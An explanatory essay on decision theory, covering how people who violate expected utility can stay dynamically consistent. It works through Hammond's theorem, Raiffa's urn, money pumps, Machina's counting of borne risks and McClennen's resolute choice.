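# Machina and McClennen on dynamic consistency without expected utility

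## Why breaking expected utility seems to mean breaking one's plans

In decision theory, a person is dynamically consistent if she chooses, at each later point, what her best initial plan prescribed for that point. Since at least the 1960s, economists and philosophers have had an argument that when chance is involved, only someone who values risky prospects by the rules of expected utility theory can always do this. According to the argument, anyone else will in some situation make a plan and then drop it, even though events unfolded in a way she had fully allowed for.

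Mark Machina, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), and the philosopher Edward McClennen replied in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Both held that people who break expected utility can keep to their plans if they later take into account what might have happened.

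The question had become pressing because expected utility now had rivals. Machina's survey *Choice Under Uncertainty* describes a theory that had gone in fifteen years from a success story of economics to "a field in flux". Chew and Epstein (1990) noted that economists had begun to treat expected utility less as the only rational way to face risk and more as a hypothesis that data could refute. By the time of Starmer's *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000), the alternatives numbered "well into double figures". If the argument about plans was sound, every one of these models described people who could not rely on themselves to follow their own plans. A psychologist might accept that, but it was a serious objection for anyone who wanted the new models to count as theories of rational choice.

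### Expected utility and the Allais choices

In this literature, a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Seventeenth-century mathematicians valued a lottery at its average payoff. That rule fails on a game from 1728 in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning $1 if this takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. The average payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the payoffs instead, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Machina puts the game's worth at about $9 for a player with $50,000 and logarithmic utility.

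The expected utility of a lottery is u(x₁)p₁ + u(x₂)p₂ + … , where each outcome x has a utility u(x) and a probability p. The utility function can take any shape that fits a person's attitude to risk. Because the probabilities enter only as multipliers, the theory implies the independence axiom, its most testable property. If a person prefers lottery A to lottery B, she must also prefer a chance p of A and otherwise Q to a chance p of B and otherwise Q, whatever Q is.

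Machina explains the appeal of the axiom with a coin flip. A person gets Q if the coin lands tails and either A or B if it lands heads, but she must name A or B before the flip. Her choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads she is in effect back to choosing between A and B, so she should name the one she prefers.

This reasoning also uses reduction, which treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, a .11 chance of playing a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 reduces to a .10 chance of $5 million.

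Many people do not choose this way. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais posed two choices. One is between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a .10 chance of $5 million, a .89 chance of $1 million and a .01 chance of nothing. The other is between a .10 chance of $5 million and a .11 chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. The most common answers are the sure million in one case and the shot at $5 million in the other. Writing u(1), u(5) and u(0) for the utilities of $1 million, $5 million and nothing, these answers require:

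u(1) > .10u(5) + .89u(1) + .01u(0), and so .11u(1) > .10u(5) + .01u(0)

.10u(5) + .90u(0) > .11u(1) + .89u(0), and so .10u(5) + .01u(0) > .11u(1)

The right-hand inequalities contradict each other, so no utility function allows both choices.

One response is that people who choose this way have made a mistake and will correct it. The statistician Leonard Savage made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem, with stakes half as large as these, and on reflection decided that he had been wrong. But Machina reports three studies that gave subjects written arguments for and against expected utility, and none found a predominant swing towards it. In one, by Kenneth MacCrimmon, only 20 percent of subjects in one experiment and 50 percent in another chose the argument for expected utility. Conformity with the axioms rose from about 60 to 75 percent after MacCrimmon interviewed the subjects,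 but he believed in the axioms, and Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suspected that his belief had influenced them. Telling people that they have broken an axiom evidently does not move most of them. The argument about plans was meant to show that they also lose something by breaking it.

### Raiffa's urn

Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, turned the Allais problem into a sequence in 1968. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells it with clock times. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Drawing an orange ball wins a fixed prize Q, while drawing a white one gives the chooser a choice between A, $1 million for sure, and B, a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 she announces which she will take if the ball is white. She draws a white ball at 9:00 and makes the choice at 9:05.

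Reducing each plan to its final probabilities gives back the four Allais lotteries.

| Prize on orange | Plan to take A | Plan to take B | An Allais chooser announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for sure | .10 of $5M, .89 of $1M, .01 of $0 | A |
| $0 | .11 of $1M, .89 of $0 | .10 of $5M, .90 of $0 | B |

At 9:05 the orange balls have been ruled out, so she faces the same choice between A and B whichever prize they carried. If she looks only at these two options, she will break one of her two plans whichever she prefers. Suppose she prefers A, the sure million. Then she keeps her plan if orange would have paid $1 million, but breaks it if orange would have paid nothing, because she announced B in that case and now takes A. If she prefers B instead, she breaks her plan for the case where orange would have paid $1 million, because she announced A and now takes B.

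She has learned nothing that she had not planned for, since the announcement was about what to do after a white ball. The economist Peter Hammond makes this point in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1991), where he argues that the rivals of expected utility can lead people to revise their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened".

### Hammond's theorem

The urn example involves one pair of choices, but Hammond's 1988 theorem covers every departure from independence. The theorem concerns decision trees, which show choices and chance events in the order they occur. In its now usual form, it rests on the conditions of reduction, dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Consequentialism here means that at each point in the tree, a person chooses as if the rest of the tree were a new problem (it is unrelated to the ethical doctrine). A person who meets all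 three conditions, and who ranks lotteries in a complete, transitive and continuous order, must maximise expected utility.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, credit the result to Hammond and explain the reasoning with two decision trees. The small tree is a choice between lotteries A and B. In the large tree, the person faces that same choice with probability p and otherwise gets Q. Suppose she takes A in the small tree.

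1. By consequentialism she also takes A if she reaches the choice in the large tree, because what remains there is identical to the small tree.
2. By dynamic consistency, taking A must then have been part of her best plan at the start of the large tree.
3. By reduction, that plan is the lottery "p of A, otherwise Q", and the plan she ranked below it is "p of B, otherwise Q".

So a preference for A over B carries over to the mixtures, for any Q and any p, which is the independence axiom. Adding continuity gives expected utility, by the standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Continuity has to be assumed separately, because independence does not guarantee it. Hammond gives the example of someone who ranks options by the probability of one favourite outcome and breaks ties by the probability of a second. Her ranking satisfies independence, but no utility function represents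 it.

As Sarin and Wakker (1994) point out in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, Hammond's "consequentialism" covers dynamic consistency and the equivalence of different trees, while his "consistency" is what most later writers call consequentialism. He thought this condition almost a tautology, because when a person reaches a decision, the remaining tree is all she actually faces, and an earlier recommendation that conflicts with her present one "carries no force". He accepted that a person may care about having kept a resolution, but argued that the description of the outcomes should then include whether she kept it. In 2022, Hammond reached independence by a different argument, showing that anyone who is to avoid predictable regret throughout all such trees must satisfy the axiom.

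Someone who does not maximise expected utility, but still ranks lotteries in a continuous order, must therefore give up one of the three conditions.

The economist Uzi Segal gave up reduction, arguing in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990) that people often violate it but seem to respect a form of independence for lotteries in stages. Such a chooser can take the .10 chance of $5 million when it comes as a single lottery and still announce A at the urn, because she does not treat the two-stage lottery as equivalent to the single one. Her announcement then matches her later choice. A drawback appears in Sarin and Wakker's example of an ice-cream vendor whose profits depend on the weather and the size of the crowd. An analyst can draw the decision tree with the weather first, the crowd first, or all four combinations at once. Sarin and Wakker proved that anyone who treats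 these trees as equivalent and solves them from the end backwards satisfies independence. A vendor who works backwards but violates independence must therefore value the business differently depending on how the tree is drawn. That may well describe laboratory subjects, but it is hard to defend as advice.

Machina and McClennen both gave up consequentialism, Machina by letting risks already borne still affect later choices and McClennen by having people carry out the plan they had resolved on. The remaining option is to give up dynamic consistency, and there are two ways to do without it.

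### Myopic and sophisticated choice

Hammond had illustrated both in 1976 with the example of a potential addict, which involves no chance. Someone is deciding whether to try a drug. Her first choice is to take it for a while and then stop, her second is never to start, and her last is to become addicted. But once she has started, she will prefer continuing to stopping.

A myopic chooser does whatever looks best at each point, without foreseeing her changes of plan. She starts, intending to stop, and ends up addicted, the outcome she ranked last. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best plan among those she will carry out. She sees that she would not carry out "take it and stop", so she compares addiction with abstinence and never starts.

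Suppose the chooser at the urn prefers A to B outright when orange pays $0. If she is sophisticated, she knows at 8:55 that she will take A at 9:05, so she announces A. Lotito observes that such a person behaves in these trees exactly like an expected utility maximiser, yet still makes the Allais choices when offered the four lotteries directly. Whether she is dynamically consistent depends partly on the definition. Lotito says she is, because she does what she planned, while Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, says she is not, because the plan she carries out is not the one she ranked best at the start. The stricter definition seems preferable here, since the other ignores the .10 chance of $5 million that the chooser gave up.

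Edi Karni and Zvi Safra (1989, 1990) made sophistication precise by treating the person as several agents, one for each decision point, who play a game with one another. Their example has the same structure as Raiffa's urn with an exit added at the start. In the urn's terms, suppose that before the draw she may leave with a .10 chance of $4.5 million, that orange pays nothing, and that she ranks leaving below the plan to take B but above the plan to take A. The agent at 9:05 will take A. Knowing this, the agent at the start compares leaving with the plan to take A, and leaves. These choices form the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that the agent at every decision point, even one that is never reached, does the best she can given what the others will do.

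Karni and Safra called the resulting conduct behavioural consistency and applied the idea to auctions with rising bids and to decisions about when to stop a search. They call a person "self-deceiving" if she knows her later preferences and still plans to take B.

### Why an abandoned plan counts as a fault

People often change their minds, and it is not obvious why a theory of rational choice should object. The usual answer is that the myopic chooser ends up with something worse, by her own ranking, than she could have had. In the tree with the exit, she stays in, planning to take B, and then takes A. Together, her choices give her a .11 chance of $1 million, which she ranked below the exit.

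A trader can exploit these preferences. Suppose again that she prefers A to B outright, and that her ticket pays $1 million on a white ball and nothing on orange. Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the $1 million with lottery B for $100. She accepts, since she prefers a .10 chance of $5 million to a .11 chance of $1 million, and $100 is not enough to reverse that preference. If the ball is orange, she is $100 down. If it is white, the trader offers the sure $1 million back for another $100, and she accepts again, leaving with $999,800. Either way, she has less than if she had kept her ticket. A trader can exploit a chooser who prefers B outright in the same way when orange pays $1 million.

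Economists call this making book against oneself, and Gul and Lantto cite eight works that make this charge or a similar one. One of them, Green's *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (1987), studies this kind of process, in which some of the uncertainty resolves and the agent can then exchange what remains for a new lottery. Philosophers speak of money pumps, and Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility, including independence.

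The pump works only on someone who does not look ahead. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second trade and refuses the first, but her foresight can lead her to refuse free information. Suppose that, at the urn with $0 on orange, she can decide between A and B either before or after she learns the colour of the ball. An expected utility maximiser never does worse by waiting. The sophisticated chooser does, because she will take A if she waits, whereas a binding choice made in ignorance secures the plan to take B, which she ranks higher. She would even pay a little not to hear the colour. Karni and Safra saw this as a strategic move in which the earlier agent restricts the later one's choice. That makes sense within their game, but it is an odd thing for one person to have to do to herself. Foresight also does not always leave her better off than myopia. In 1990 Valentino Dardanoni constructed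 a case in which behavioural consistency led to an outcome that was Pareto-dominated by the result of myopic choice. None of the agents within the person did better from the foresight, and at least one did worse.

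## Machina's answer: risks already borne still count

Machina took the charge seriously. Etchart-Vincent quotes him as saying that economists are responsible for what their models imply in social settings. He kept dynamic consistency as a requirement but disputed consequentialism, because he thought that someone who violates expected utility has no reason to treat what remains of a decision tree as a new problem.

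His reason concerns separability. Expected utility is a sum, so each outcome contributes to it independently of the others. But for Allais choosers, the value of one branch depends on what the other branches hold. As Lotito explains, they would swap lottery B for the sure million only when the other .89 of the probability also pays $1 million.

Suppose such a person has drawn a white ball from Raiffa's urn. If she now judges A and B on their own, she ignores the orange balls, even though they determined her plan. Machina described consequentialism as "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability" that these people reject. On this view, Hammond's theorem assumes about later choices much of what it is meant to prove about preferences.

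Machina wrote that for a person with non-separable preferences, a risk that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant. In roughly the same way, what someone wants for dinner may well depend on what she had for lunch.

### Ranking the options at a later point

Let V be the person's preference function at the start, which assigns a value to every lottery. Suppose she has passed a chance p₁ of outcome x₁ and a chance p₂ of outcome x₂, and neither came about. By Machina's rule, she ranks each option Z that is now open to her by

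V(x₁, p₁; x₂, p₂; Z, 1 − p₁ − p₂)

The borne outcomes keep the probabilities they had at the start, and Z takes the probability that remains.

Her initial plan then stays optimal. Suppose it prescribed option Z\* at this point, but some other option Z′ ranks higher when she arrives. Then V is higher with Z′ in the formula than with Z\*. But V with Z′ is also the value she gave, at the start, to a plan that prescribed Z′ here and otherwise matched her own. She would therefore have ranked that plan above her best plan, which is impossible.

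The rule makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser. The formula becomes p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + (1 − p₁ − p₂) × (expected utility of Z). The first two terms are the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on the expected utility of Z.

The rule is harder for other people to follow. If a branch they have passed contained a decision, they have to remember what they would have chosen there, because that choice determines which risks they have borne. They also cannot solve a tree by working backwards from the end. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that anyone who gives up consequentialism loses this standard method of dynamic programming, which finds the best choice in each part of a tree separately. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours and each colour leads to a choice between two options. An expected utility maximiser makes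 ten comparisons, while a person with non-separable preferences may have to compare 1,024 complete plans.

### The urn with numbers

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, is one of the rivals to expected utility. It applies a weighting function w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, the value of a lottery is

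V = w(chance of at least $1 million) + w(chance of $5 million)

With w(p) = p, this is expected utility. The function w(p) = p² instead describes a cautious person, who counts a .5 chance as only .25. The table shows how she values A, the sure million, and B, the 10/11 chance of $5 million, depending on which borne risk she includes.

| Borne risk | Value with A | Value with B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
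| None | 1 | 1.653 | B |
| .89 chance of $1 million | 1 | 0.9901 | A |
| .89 chance of $0 | 0.0121 | 0.0200 | B |

In the middle row, for example, B gives a .99 chance of at least $1 million and a .10 chance of $5 million, so its value is .99² + .10² = 0.9901.

She faces the same prospects in every row, but how much she minds B's .01 chance of nothing varies. If orange would have paid $1 million, B lowers her chance of getting at least $1 million from 1 to .99, which reduces the value by 0.0199. If orange would have paid nothing, B lowers that chance from .11 to .10, which reduces the value by 0.0021. The chance of $5 million adds 0.01 in either case, which outweighs the smaller loss but not the larger one.

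Machina distinguished four types of agent, labelled with Greek letters. One type maximises expected utility. The other three do not, and they differ in how they handle later choices. Some are myopic, as Lotito notes, although Machina did not use that word. Others are sophisticated, and the "γ-people" count risks they have already borne. With the weighting function above, these three types behave as follows at the urn.

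| Agent | If orange pays $1 million | Value at the start | If orange pays $0 | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | announces A, takes B | 0.9901 | announces B, takes B | 0.0200 |
| Sophisticated | announces B, takes B | 0.9901 | announces B, takes B | 0.0200 |
| γ-person | announces A, takes A | 1 | announces B, takes B | 0.0200 |

When orange pays $1 million, the myopic and sophisticated choosers end up with the same lottery, which both rank below the sure million. Looking ahead only saves the sophisticated chooser from changing her plan.

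The trader cannot exploit the γ-person either. Suppose orange pays $1 million and, before the draw, she has paid $100 to replace lottery B, her prize on white, with the sure million. After a white ball is drawn, she still prefers the million, so she refuses to pay again to get B back. She also has no reason to avoid free information, because she makes the same choice whether she decides before or after learning the colour.

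However, she ends up with a different kind of preferences from those she started with. Let a be the chance that an option gives her at least $1 million, and b the chance that it gives her $5 million. Once she has borne a .89 chance of $1 million, she ranks options by (.89 + .11a)² + (.11b)², which multiplies out to .7921 + .1958a + .0121a² + .0121b². The chance of at least $1 million now counts almost in proportion to its size, while the chance of $5 million still counts by its square, so no single weighting function describes both.

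In *Who Are I*, a review of research on people whose plans change over time, He and Zhou (2021) observe that one can always find later preferences that keep an initial plan optimal. They think it more interesting to ask whether these can be of the same type as the initial preferences. In this example they are not. The proof that the plan stays optimal works for any V, so it cannot show that the rule is reasonable. To show that, Machina needed a case in which a borne risk plainly ought to matter.

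### Mom's coin

In his best-known example, Mom has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to either. She flips, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds her that she prefers a coin flip to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to flip again. Mom refuses, because he has had his chance.

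Mom's preferences violate expected utility. If both outcomes have the same utility, a coin flip between them has that utility too, so under expected utility she cannot strictly prefer the flip. Her preferences are not eccentric, though. Choosing fairly by lot is an old idea, and the economist Peter Diamond had used a similar case in 1967. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak notions of fairness in people's chances conflict with the independence axiom.

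If Mom were a consequentialist in the sense of this debate, she would have to grant Benjamin's request. She would face the same options as before the flip and would again prefer to flip. The same would happen after every flip, so neither child would ever get the treat. Under Machina's rule, she counts the one-half chance Benjamin has already had. Giving Abigail the treat then completes a lottery in which each child had a one-half chance. Flipping again would give Benjamin a three-quarters chance overall and Abigail one-quarter, which Mom likes less.

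The philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use the same arithmetic to argue against tossing again. They suggest that a chance of a good can be worth something in itself, and that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half the good. If so, a fair toss benefits both people however the coin lands, and tossing again takes part of that benefit away from the winner.

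So a sensible person's next choice can depend on something that might have happened but didn't. This is awkward for Hammond, who regarded consequentialism as almost a tautology.

But one could reply using his own treatment of kept resolutions, which he wrote into the description of the outcomes. By the same method, "Abigail gets the treat after a fair flip" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because Mom picked her". If Mom assigns more utility to the fair version, she maximises expected utility after all and does not want to flip again. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that one can model the case either way. They say that with the fuller description, Mom satisfies consequentialism at least formally, though perhaps not the philosophical view behind it.

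The choice of description matters a good deal for Allais's choices, though hardly at all for Mom, who gives Abigail the treat in both versions. If outcomes may include past or forgone chances, "nothing, when I could have had a sure million" need not be the same outcome as plain "nothing", and the common answers to Allais's questions no longer contradict expected utility. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for plain nothing, $1 million and $5 million, those answers fit expected utility as long as the disappointing nothing has a utility below −9. A defender of expected utility who redescribes Mom's outcomes therefore has to explain why someone who gives the common Allais answers may not do the same. If that person may, Hammond's theorem is no longer an argument against those answers.

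One could allow a redescription only where the person really cares about the difference. That seems sensible, but it turns a question about consistency into one about what she cares about. Redescribing outcomes also conflicts with the standard derivation of expected utility, which requires people to rank lotteries over all the outcomes, including a lottery that gives "Abigail gets the treat after a fair flip" for certain. No such lottery can exist, because a flip that Abigail is certain to win is not fair.

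Gul and Lantto doubt that the example has much to do with risk. They find Machina's general argument against consequentialism "quite compelling", but they think a risk already borne should matter only if it changed what the person can still obtain. If she has the same options as at the start, they see no cause for disappointment or elation, and expect her to choose as she would have then. Mom has the same options after the flip, so by this condition she should flip again. Gul and Lantto set her case aside because they think it depends on equity and an indivisible prize.

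This objection has some force. Benjamin's lost chance matters because he had a claim on Mom's fairness, and Abigail would have a grievance if Mom flipped again. At the urn there is only one person, and she wrongs nobody by changing her mind. Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend their argument to every departure from expected utility. They consider Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because they like to know their chances. If such a person learns before betting that the ball is not green, her one-third chance of winning with red becomes a chance somewhere between one-third and certainty. Bradley and Stefánsson would rather give up reduction in this case, because they see no lasting benefit that she would protect by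 sticking to her plan and think that she would be ignoring what she has learned.

An Allais chooser could answer that she, too, cares about chances in themselves. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends a position of this kind, arguing that if a person's attitudes to risky prospects are part of what she ultimately wants, her choices in decision trees cannot show that she is irrational. But she can give this answer only if it is true of her. Someone who wants only money, and regards risk purely as a means to it, has much less reason than Mom to let a missed chance guide her.

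### How far back borne risks count

Machina's rule starts from the preferences a person has at the beginning of the tree, but it is not obvious where a tree begins. Suppose the cautious chooser with w(p) = p² reached the urn, where orange pays $1 million, only because a coin landed tails the night before. Heads would have paid her $5 million. She has now drawn a white ball. If she counts no borne risk, she takes B. If she counts the orange balls, she takes A, by 1 to 0.9901. If she also counts the coin toss, choosing A gives her equal chances overall of $5 million and $1 million, worth 1 + .5² = 1.25. Choosing B gives her a .55 chance overall of $5 million and a .995 chance of at least $1 million, worth .55² + .995² = 1.2925, so she takes B again.

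A casino example by Nicholas Barberis, which He and Zhou retell, raises a similar problem for the rule. A gambler can play up to ten even bets of $1. At the start, she plans to play the tenth if she has won the other nine, because she gives too much weight to the 1 in 1,024 chance of winning them all. After nine wins, that chance is one in two, she no longer exaggerates it, and she may prefer to stop. If she follows Machina's rule, she plays on, because she still counts the losses she might have suffered along the way. She seems to gain nothing by this except keeping to her plan.

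Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, offers one way to limit which past risks count. Writing about choices where the probabilities are unknown, he argues that the relevant contingencies are those the decision maker herself envisages and plans for, not those a theorist selects. If Machina's rule were limited in this way, last night's coin would matter only if she made her plan for the urn before the toss. Two people with the same preferences and the same luck could then choose differently after a white ball is drawn, because one of them had started planning a day earlier.

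## McClennen's answer: carrying out the plan, and how it differs from Machina's

In McClennen's account, people choose by considering the plan they made earlier, rather than the risks they have borne, which is what Machina had them consider. A resolute person, in McClennen's sense, adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even at points where they would choose differently if choosing afresh.

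In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen derived the independence axiom and the requirement of a complete and transitive ranking from several plausible-looking conditions on choice in decision trees. Someone who violates independence has to give up one of these conditions, and McClennen wanted to decide which one on pragmatic grounds, by asking how well that person does by her own standards. McClennen's chapter *Connections* (1990) presents resolute choice as "a pragmatically defensible solution to a very specific problem", that of staying dynamically consistent without expected utility.

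### Hammond's principle in four parts

Lotito explains the conditions with a tree from McClennen's book, which uses a choice problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but she prefers a .33 chance of $2,500 to a .34 chance of $2,400. Expected utility does not allow both. If the utility of nothing is zero, her first preference requires:

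u(2400) > (33/34)u(2500), and so .34u(2400) > .33u(2500)

In the tree, she first decides whether to enter a gamble or take a side option. If she enters, she has a .34 chance of reaching a second choice and otherwise gets nothing. The second choice is between $2,400 for sure and a lottery with a 33/34 chance of $2,500. The side option gives her a .34 chance of $2,401 and otherwise pays $1.

Her favourite plan is to enter and then take the lottery, which gives her a .33 chance of $2,500 overall. She ranks the plan to enter and then take the $2,400 last. The side option pays a dollar more than that plan, but a dollar is too little to make her prefer it to her favourite.

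McClennen divided Hammond's principle into four conditions. Applied to this tree in order, they lead to a contradiction:

1. Simple reduction: if a plan takes only one choice, made at the start, she judges it by its final lottery. Suppose a machine could make the second choice on instructions she gives at the start. She would tell it to take the lottery, because that gives her the .33 chance of $2,500.
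2. Coincidence of normal and extensive form: she accepts a plan that she must carry out step by step (the extensive form) exactly when she would accept it with the machine (the normal form). So she also accepts the plan to enter and take the lottery herself.
3. Dynamic consistency: at any later point that an accepted plan can reach, she accepts the continuations of the plans she accepted at the start, and no others. So she takes the lottery at the second choice.
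4. Separability, McClennen's name for consequentialism: she chooses as if the rest of the tree were a new problem. So she would also take the lottery if someone simply offered her the two options.

But if someone simply offers her the two options, she takes the $2,400. With her preferences, she cannot meet all four conditions.

In the usual version of Hammond's theorem, reduction includes both simple reduction and the coincidence of forms. The economist Robin Cubitt remarked in 1996 that McClennen never fully explains what the two forms are. Still, it helps to separate the two conditions, because a sophisticated chooser satisfies simple reduction and violates only the coincidence of forms.

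### Three ways through the tree

The myopic and sophisticated choosers act as they did at the urn with an exit. The myopic one enters but takes the $2,400 if she reaches the second choice, so she gives up dynamic consistency. If the same chance event decides both the gamble and the side option, she ends up with a dollar less than the side option would have given her, whatever happens.

The sophisticated chooser takes the side option. This violates the coincidence of forms, because she would tell the machine to take the lottery but rejects the same plan when she has to carry it out herself.

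The resolute chooser enters and takes the lottery at the second choice. She violates separability, since she would take the $2,400 if she faced the same two options as a new problem.

| Chooser | Gives up | Overall lottery | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Dynamic consistency | .34 chance of $2,400 | $816 |
| Sophisticated | Coincidence of forms | .34 chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 | $817 |
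| Resolute | Separability | .33 chance of $2,500 | $825 |

The averages are close, but only the resolute chooser gets the lottery that all three ranked first.

The cost of sophistication is easier to see in another tree, from Rabinowicz's (1995) *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*. It uses Allais's payoffs, and its side option is the favourite plan minus a small fee. In McClennen's tree, this would mean paying $1 at the start to have the machine take the lottery. The sophisticated chooser pays, while the resolute chooser gets the same lottery for nothing and is a dollar better off whatever happens. Etchart-Vincent makes a similar contrast with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. A resolute Ulysses would have listened and then sailed on without being tied.

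As Rabinowicz points out, the sophisticated chooser can reply that she would not have carried out the cheaper plan, so it was never open to her and she has no reason to regret missing it. This reply is fair if people cannot carry out such plans, but McClennen thought they could.

### What the later self gains

McClennen's defence treats a person as a series of selves over time who can cooperate. In a passage that Etchart-Vincent quotes, he argued that resolution is feasible if the earlier and the later self "can reasonably expect to benefit from such a policy". Once they see that they will lose these benefits by acting separately, each has a reason to give up some of her own satisfaction. McClennen thought this required only a "community of interests" among the successive selves, not a single self that persists through time.

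In the tree with the fee, the argument works well, because every self does better than under the sophisticated plan. If the person reaches the second choice, her later self has the lottery without having paid $1 for it. If she does not, her later self ends up with $0 instead of losing $1.

McClennen's own tree is a harder case. Suppose the resolute chooser has entered and the first chance event is over. If she was unlucky, she has nothing, but the side option would have paid her $1. If she was lucky, she is about to take the lottery, but the side option would have paid her $2,401, and in a fresh choice she would prefer even $2,400 to the lottery. Judged this way, both of her possible later selves would have done better with the side option, and only her initial self gains from resolution.

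McClennen could reply that the later self should not judge her position in this way, because she took part in the whole gamble and the whole gamble was better. But a self who accepts that has already given up separability. The appeal to mutual gains was supposed to give her a reason to give it up, and in this tree it does not seem to.

McClennen's talk of a policy might help. Over many such trees, entering and taking the lottery averages $8 more than the side option, so the later selves might gain as a group even if some lose. But the lottery at the second choice averages about $2,426, so someone who judged by long-run averages would prefer it to the $2,400 anyway and would need no resolution.

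### The toxin puzzle

Even when a plan benefits every self, it can be hard to see why the later self should carry it out. The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the best-known example in 1983. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she qualifies, she receives the money in the morning and keeps it whether or not she drinks. By the afternoon she has nothing to gain by drinking. If she knows this at midnight, it is unclear how she can form the intention.

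The second choice in McClennen's tree raises a similar difficulty. The resolute chooser wanted a .33 chance of $2,500, and she has now got through the riskiest part of that gamble. She can still take the $2,400, and would if she were choosing afresh. Etchart-Vincent describes the puzzle as a cornerstone of the debate between defenders of sophistication and defenders of resolution.

McClennen answers that a resolute person can form the intention and then drink. A sophisticated person would need some device to force her to drink, and might have to pay for it. The resolute person needs no such device because she treats her evaluation at the start as settling what she should do later. She also knows that the benefits, in McClennen's words, "will have to be forgone if the self cannot act resolutely". The puzzle suits his defence better than his own tree does, because the afternoon self, with $1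 million and a day's illness, is far better off than she would have been without the intention.

This shows why it is good to be a resolute person, but it may not show that drinking is rational once the money has arrived. Rabinowicz separates these two questions in *Money Pump with Foresight*. He constructs a money pump that works even on people who look ahead, if their preferences are cyclic and the trader is persistent. He grants that a resolute person would escape it, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action at the time of acting rather than to a whole sequence of actions. Gustafsson goes further in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he argues against the claim that one can rationally escape a pump by sticking to a plan.

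Another worry is that people may be unable to become resolute by trying. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that people can't reach some states of mind, such as sleep or spontaneity, by aiming at them. Etchart-Vincent considers whether resolution is like this, and thinks the comparison is too strong. She draws on the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who held that people make private rules and treat each temptation as a test of the rule. Breaking a rule once sets a precedent that makes it harder to keep the next time.

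This is a believable account of how people stay sober or keep to a diet. But if the chooser takes the lottery to protect her future willpower, she has an ordinary forward-looking reason to take it, and a sophisticated chooser could act on the same reason. Protecting her willpower also gives her no motive in a tree she will face only once, with no further temptations to come, and McClennen needed people to carry out the plan in that case too.

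### Cooperation within limits

Jaffray assumes that the selves are willing to cooperate up to a point, and looks for procedures a decision analyst could use to help them. He thinks the selves are more likely to cooperate than separate people are, because parts of one mind cannot hide their intentions from each other.

In the least demanding version, which he calls justifiable choice, each self promises only to avoid decisions that belong solely to dominated plans. One plan dominates another if it pays at least as much whatever happens, and more in some case. In McClennen's tree, the only plan that includes taking the $2,400 is one that the side option beats by a dollar. The later self therefore rules out taking the money, which leaves the lottery. The self at the start then works backwards through the reduced tree and enters. She has carried out the resolute plan using the same method as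 sophisticated choosers.

This works only because of the side option. Without it, no plan dominates taking the $2,400, so the later self takes the money, whereas McClennen's resolute chooser would still take the lottery. Justifiable choice protects people from money pumps, and they never pay to avoid information. But Jaffray constructs a decision tree in which it leads to a dominated plan, because decisions that each belong to some good plan can combine into a bad one.

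Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, has the selves choose among complete undominated plans instead. The analyst lists such plans, for example by assigning probabilities to the possible events and finding the plan with the highest expected payoff. Dynamic programming can do this quickly, without comparing every plan in the tree. Then, starting from the last decisions, each self vetoes any plan that is worse for her than the best continuation still available by more than a fixed amount. The first self picks the remaining plan she likes best.

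Suppose there is no side option and, in a fresh choice, the lottery is worth $2,300 to her. Taking the lottery at the second choice then costs her later self $100. If the later self will give up that much, she doesn't veto the plan, and the self at the start picks it. If she will give up only $50, she vetoes it. If the selves will give up any amount, the procedure selects whichever listed plan is best at the start, much as McClennen recommends. If they will give up only a little, they may veto every plan on the list.

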